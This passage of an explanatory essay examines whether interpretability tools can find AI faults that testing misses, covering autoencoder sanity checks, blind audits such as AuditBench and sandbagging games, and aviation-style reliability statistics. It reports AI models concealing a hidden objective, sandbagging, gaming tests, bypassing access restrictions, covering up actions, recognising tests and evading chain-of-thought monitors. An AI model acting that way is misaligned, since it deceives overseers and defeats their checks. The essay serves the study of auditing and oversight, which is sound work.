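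The trained and random networks did differ. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a growing variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The label scores don't measure this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of chess-playing models found that autoencoders extracted far more from trained networks than from random ones, so the problem may be worst for language.

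Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. Before that, they tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, found 99.9 per cent of them.

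In real models some features are far more common than others. When the data had that pattern, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most frequent. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still leave out most of the rare features, because getting them wrong adds little to the average error. This makes it harder to find the features behind rare events such as hard braking.

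The team then trained autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with deliberately restricted versions. One version had its feature directions fixed at random values. Another could move them only a limited distance from their random starting points. A third had its encoder weights fixed at random, so chance largely decided which inputs activated each feature. The table shows the main comparison, where higher scores are better.

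| What the score measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling, because interventions are supposed to be the strong evidence. A partly random autoencoder supported targeted edits as well as a trained one did. So a successful edit shows that the direction can be used to change the model's behaviour, but not that it is one of the units the model computes with.

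However, parts of each handicapped version still learned normally, so these versions were not pure noise. Where the directions could move a little, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 that training is free to choose, which is a lot of freedom. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the scores but much weaker evidence against the trained features themselves.

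### Too many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

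They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 for the inputs 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.5 for 10 and 0.9 for 11. An analyst who counts everything above 0.2 as "on" will call it an OR gate. A cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate, and with a cut-off of 0.45 it copies the first input. Each reading may be consistent with some reading of the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

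Working in the other direction, from algorithm to network, didn't help. XOR can be computed in more than one way, for instance as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where intervening on the neurons had the same effect as changing a step of the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 such places.

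When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for large models, which have to perform many tasks. But when the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear with scale has to show why.

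Perhaps an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what a model does and allows people to control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Accepting more than one explanation seems right for some purposes, but not when rival explanations agree on every tested input and disagree about the others. In city traffic, for example, this would be true of "brakes for red lights" and "brakes for the car in front". This is the same underspecification problem, applied to explanations instead of models.

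A stricter criterion would rule out some of the competing explanations. The circuits only had to work by themselves, without any account of the parts left out. The clock explanation of modular addition passed a stricter test: removing its ten directions ruined the network's answers, which rules out any explanation that doesn't use them. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving towards criteria of this kind, but they doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would settle the matter, because simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one in their experiments.

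### A contest with simple probes

Even an imperfect method may be good enough for practical work. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had done a lot of work on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot based on Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a nasty sentence contains.

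The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected autoencoders to do better on this test because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental cues than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar ones, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar examples than a probe trained on the original activations, so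 the autoencoder seems to have lost some of the relevant information.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder worked and the probe found a useful mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues don't claim to know which, and they say that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They moved most of their effort to other research because of the lack of clear successes elsewhere, but stressed that they did not think autoencoders were useless.

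The features had one success, which was to reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these cues before the main comparison, which helped the ordinary probes because they might otherwise have relied on the brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also expose accidental cues and poor data. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions, and they warn that better reconstruction may not mean better results on tasks people care about.

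An inspector who already knows what to look for should therefore start with a probe. These contests provide much less evidence about how well a method finds faults that nobody has thought of. Finding such faults is the main reason for having an unlabelled dictionary, and researchers test this ability in other ways, such as blind audits.

### What a finding should have to survive

Barez and colleagues report growing pressure on the field to make claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. The claim "This feature represents red lights" is hard to refute, because almost any odd response can pass for an exception. A better claim would be that suppressing the feature on an empty road will stop the car from braking in at least nine out of ten scenes, and that suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength won't. The analyst should write down the prediction before running the test.

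The failures above also suggest which comparisons to demand. Heat maps and feature labels need to be compared with those from a network with random weights, autoencoders with a partly random autoencoder, and detectors with a simple probe. Smith and colleagues point out that average scores can also mislead, because scoring a random sample of features gives every feature equal weight, however often it responds. A dictionary could score well with thousands of clear features that rarely respond and a few unreadable ones that respond all the time, so the team tried weighting each feature by how often it responds.

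Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which an autoencoder's features depended heavily on the random seed used to initialise it. A feature that appears in one run but not the next may still be real, but readers won't know about the doubt if a report mentions only the first run. Checking for this takes a lot of computing, about 12 hours per autoencoder in their own study. They repeated most of the main measurements with three seeds at one setting, and the label scores come from a single run. A driving model has two sources of variation, since the carmaker can retrain the model as well as the autoencoder.

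Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs standardised evaluation, and propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims. They also ask whether understanding a model makes it safer, and say it is unclear whether present methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They list false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, among the risks of the work itself. An inspector who relies on a wrong explanation could well be worse off than one who knows they have no explanation.

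### Readable neurons and complete explanations

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still cover only a small part of the model. This became the subject of a public argument in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire AI, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than the theory of superposition suggests. He had earlier co-written *Zoom In*, which helped establish the opposite view.

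His best-known example is that paper's cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is a decent test, because the V-shape idea predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars. The cat legs on the original list fit the idea less obviously.

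Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, then comes to respond to related things as well. In one language model, a neuron that responded to the letter pair "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. On this account, most of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to comes from related meanings, and little or none from superposition.

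The figures for language models sound dramatic. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of them. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, a preliminary audit put the share at roughly 90 per cent, with another 7 per cent doing two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood. (The Qwen audit counted "poles", presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation.)

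The old and new figures measure different things. The 2023 project counted neurons that its automated tools could explain, while "one main meaning" allows for related meanings and for weak responses that may mean something else. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, and they also come from different models. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since with 500 neurons the margin on 70 per cent is about four points either way. Even at 70 per cent, GPT-2 XL would have some 92,000 neurons without one main meaning.

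Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. This is a serious objection. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and he found that the addresses contained "pr" words once he decoded them. That connection was real, but a determined person with a good language model can find a connection between almost any two things, and without a control nobody can say how often that happens. One control would be to create fake neurons by mixing the top examples of two unrelated neurons, include them among the real ones, and count how many fakes the auditors also judge to have one main meaning.

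Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. He argues that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a list of single-neuron meanings doesn't describe what any of the pairs do. Chris Olah, who led the circuits work, has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

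Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pull out one vague concept such as deception. He also hopes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates observations, explanations and speculation, and that a technical paper with the language-model experiments is still to come.

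The essay gives a good reinterpretation of some famous neurons and a preliminary estimate that many others can be interpreted. It hasn't shown that these interpretations together explain any model's behaviour. How much that matters depends on what an inspector wants to know. A partial explanation and a few well-chosen interventions may be enough to find out whether the traffic light affects the braking. But to establish that nothing else can make the car brake, or stop it from braking, the inspector would need to know about the neurons and combinations that nobody has interpreted.

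## Can looking inside a model reveal faults that testing missed?

A blind audit is the most direct way to find out. One group trains a model to have a particular fault, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the fault, it can count how often the investigators are right and compare those who studied the model's activations with those who only read its outputs. Nobody can score an audit of a real model this way, because there is no list of its faults to check against.

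### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known blind audit. Companies often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The team taught a language model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others as well, as if its aim were to please the reward model rather than the user. The team also trained it to conceal this.

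Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. How much examining the activations helped is unclear, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, and searching that data for documents about reward models might have been enough.

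People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden objective only 13 per cent of the time, partly because agents fixated on their early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. However, they had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

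### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Testing tools on one model with one fault can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One fault was always flattering the user, for example, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team planted each fault in two ways, either with example conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used example answers that didn't reveal the fault, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

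The investigator was an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. Three of the tools are unusual ways of prompting. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In text completion, the target continues text outside the chat format. The researchers also built versions of these three tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent found the fault.

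| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6 |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2 |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The scoring was generous because the agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every model also had a planted fault, so the agent could never mistakenly report a fault in a model that had none.

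The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. One kind of steering, honesty steering, used a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on false leads. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their fault from documents and had the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training.

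In some cases, an internal tool helped the agent find what chatting had missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government helped it decide what to ask about. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 of 16 with each of two of the output-only tools.

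Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped find this fault, but user sampling with a helper revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target kept inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The internal tools were at a disadvantage because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles all used activations from 50 generic prompts, where a fault that appears only with certain users might leave no trace. The autoencoder was also trained on the ordinary version of Llama, so its dictionary may have had no entry for something that the extra training added.

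The task in AuditBench also differs from the one in the earlier game. The hidden faults in AuditBench are behaviours, which the right prompt can bring out. In the game with the reward model, investigators had to explain why a model did several odd things, and a list of odd outputs doesn't contain the reason. This may be why interpretability tools looked more useful in that game, although the two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to be sure.

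The three best tools in AuditBench all require a target model that can write. A driving model that outputs only a path can't write the user's next message or continue a text. The nearest equivalent to these tools for a driving model would be a program that generates thousands of varied road scenes, and AuditBench provides no evidence about how that would compare with a probe.

### Good evidence that the investigator didn't use

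Testing every design with full agent runs would have been too slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether a tool's output contained useful information about the planted fault. Tools that did well on this check didn't always help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Some tools distracted agents. Those given summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in long conversations, questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and missed faults they would normally have found.

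Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence they had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A person or a stronger agent might have done better. Bricken and colleagues had found that their agents sometimes struggled where a human wouldn't, for instance in keeping track of a long investigation.

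Someone who already knows what fault a model has can easily pick the relevant feature out of a list of fifty. Showing that a tool reveals a known fault is therefore weak evidence that it will help an inspector who doesn't know what to look for.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which auditors looked for models that sandbag. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look weak. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Some of the models sandbagged on certain tests. The others were harmless, but some of them had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. Auditors could avoid missing any fault by rejecting every model, so the game penalised this.

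The auditors misjudged most of the models. Reading outputs failed when a sandbagging model had learned to imitate a weaker one, because its mistakes looked genuine. Linear probes for deception did better and correctly identified one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But they gave false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. Training each model briefly on a correct example from the test worked best. It reliably brought out hidden ability, but it also improved some of the harmless models.

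The faults in all these games were planted, and it isn't clear whether that makes them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier. They cite research showing that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An agent that compared activations from before and after such training could work out what the training was about much better than agents that only used prompts. A natural fault may be spread more widely, with no copy of the model from before the fault to compare against. Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect that theirs are harder to find. They trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that learned to sandbag by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

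The faults that companies find in their own models don't look much like the planted ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing a restriction that required a token or a fee for access to data. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These cases suggest a general tendency to work around obstacles, which may not correspond to any single feature inside the model.

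### Internal analysis before a release

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each new model. By 2026, these cards regularly included analysis of the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Some of its features were labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the output.

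For Mythos Preview and then for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic selected internal features linked to worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking. It searched training records for moments when these features responded unusually strongly, grouped the results, and had people read them. The Mythos Preview system card describes two cover-ups, in which Anthropic says the model hid a way around a permission and hid its access to the correct answer to a task.

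A careful reader might have noticed such actions in the records without any internal analysis. But training produces far more text than people can read, so it helps to know which parts to read first. The main weakness, as with probes, is that the analysts chose the concepts in advance, so the method may well miss a kind of fault that those concepts don't cover.

Internal analysis can also help explain a fault that tests have already revealed. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This affects how to fix the fault, because teaching a model that an action is forbidden won't help if the model already represents it that way. However, a feature for rule-breaking might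 activate simply because the text describes someone ignoring a rule. Changing the feature's activation and checking whether the model's behavior changes would give better evidence.

There is little sign that internal analysis has determined whether a model gets released. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this to the model's ability to find security flaws in almost any important software. Capability tests and demonstrations can reveal this ability without anyone studying the model's activations.

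The models' behaviour also changed Anthropic's view of their alignment in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's main evidence for the model's alignment is its score on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The company calls this audit its most comprehensive alignment test and says that its testing still has limits.

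### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a simulated scenario is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is simulated. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and researchers can count these remarks. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than its predecessor. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's admission that further analysis suggested the opposite. The model could often distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it.

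A model's activations can sometimes reveal that it suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. *Section 4a*, from a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports internal evidence that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of the records from behavioural audits. Counting only the model's written remarks would miss any of these cases in which it didn't mention the possibility. This is the best example so far of internal analysis providing information that outputs alone couldn't, although it concerns the quality of the tests rather than a fault in the model.

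To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and run the test again. With Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, so the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes internal representations that could largely separate tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment also applies here, because removing a direction can change more than one thing.

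Measurements of how often a model mentions tests don't always agree. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model did so more often than other recent models in Anthropic's own measurements but less often in Petri's, and that Anthropic seemed confident Petri was wrong. Anthropic responded with a pilot inside the company and with test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated how often the model recognised tests.

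Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument that the models are safe enough. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also said models may have a better understanding of how it monitors them than researchers believe.

This problem could affect driving models as well as chatbots. A driving model has no motive to behave well for an inspector, but it can still encode the difference between simulated and real camera images, much as the X-ray networks could identify the hospital. If its braking depended on that difference, good results in the simulator would be misleading.

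### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, which is much easier than interpreting activations but works only if the text reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour.

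OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

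More reassuringly, the same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitors that raised these flags relied partly on the chain of thought, the drop could also be due to Astra writing less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Internal analysis is an obvious candidate, since a probe can read activations whether or not the model writes anything down.

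Changes in how companies build models could make looking inside them more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so do more of their computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

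### Companies that audit themselves

Nearly all the internal evidence about commercial models comes from the companies that sell them. These companies choose which features to search for, which cases to publish and how to describe the risk. Anthropic has published unflattering findings about its models, but outsiders can't easily tell what it left out. The critique of the Opus 4.8 card adds that the AI systems that judged the model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The August risk report also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

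Outside evaluation has so far done little to solve this. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It had API access for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR studied whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. An API normally returns a model's outputs but not its activations, so an outside group with this kind of access couldn't repeat the internal analyses.

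## Why is testing alone said to be too little for safety-critical systems?

An outside group that sees only a model's outputs can still test it for as long as the money lasts. For the most dangerous uses, that may never be long enough. Software engineers argued this about ordinary programs in the early 1990s, and Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, make a similar argument about a neural network that helps to land aircraft. Spelled out, it has four premises:

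1. In a safety-critical use, the tolerable rate of failure is very low.
2. Tests cover only conditions that somebody foresaw.
3. A trained model may behave differently in other conditions.
4. Someone who knows how the model works can predict what it will do there.

If all four claims are true, somebody should study how the model works internally before people's lives depend on it. The statistics of rare failures are the strongest part of the argument, and the claim about prediction is the weakest.

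### How low the failure rate has to be

The aviation industry aims for at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if one system fails at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

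Failures need not be as rare in other uses as in aviation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, so a car that merely matched human drivers could fail about 270 times as often as the aviation target allows. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where people make so many mistakes that even a moderately dependable machine would often reduce the risk.

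### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *λ* of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. If *λ* is 3/*n*, this probability is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the test miles resemble future miles.

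Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives the shortest possible test:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

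A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A realistic fleet will have some fatal crashes, which lengthens the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet.

Under the rule, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One unit running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 units would need about 342 years.

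Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND work, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, and 100 cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. This is a sensible way to get early evidence, but it assumes that driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers. A car that never had minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian could have fewer crashes and more deaths.

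### Debugging, simulation and redundancy

Even if the trend during testing suggests that a program will become reliable enough as developers fix its faults, finding those faults can take too long. Butler and Finelli examined such trends at NASA with data from six programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

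Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing a system improves it more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults are rarer, so removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Simulation can shorten testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs per second, which removes the advantage. Computers have become much faster since then, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt then is whether the simulator and the program that checks each answer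 can be trusted. This doubt is serious for a driving model, because it may respond differently to simulated and real camera images. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

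Redundancy can also reduce failures, but experiments with separately written programs found a much smaller benefit than independent failures would give. If two models each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Networks trained on the same data could well share even more weaknesses. In the CoinRun experiments, agents trained with different random seeds all ran past the coin.

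### Conditions outside the tests

The claim that tests cover only foreseen conditions is true of scenarios that engineers write in advance, but driving on public roads can also expose a car to conditions nobody foresaw. Road tests still cover only conditions common enough to turn up during the test, in the places where it is held. A dangerous situation that arises once in a billion miles will probably be missing from both kinds of test.

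There is good evidence that trained models can behave differently in new conditions. The pneumonia network did worse at an unfamiliar hospital, and copies of an image classifier with nearly equal test scores differed on pixelated photographs. Ordinary software has a similar problem. If a bridge beam holds when overloaded, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will hold smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has no such measure of stress, because particular combinations of events cause its failures. Conventional programmers can at least check a specification and readable code, as Valentin and colleagues point out, whereas a network learns its rules from data.

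Some models cope well with new conditions, however, and the argument gives no way to tell in advance which ones. Knowing the mechanism is supposed to help with this. The clock explanation of modular addition supports predictions because it covers nearly the whole computation, but explanations of larger networks are partial and harder to trust. Valentin and colleagues say that a full mechanistic account of a deep network remains out of reach, and they look instead for conditions that any trustworthy model would have to meet, such as relying more on the shape of the runway than on the haze or colours in the image.

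### What evidence about the design is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version of the calculation, which lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence about a design. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* express what the assessor believed before the test. Their "complete ignorance" corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours then has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion.

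When *a* is 1, *b* adds to the hours of testing. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the developer can run only 1,000 hours of tests. The earlier evidence then has to be equivalent to the other 999,000 hours, so the assessor has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

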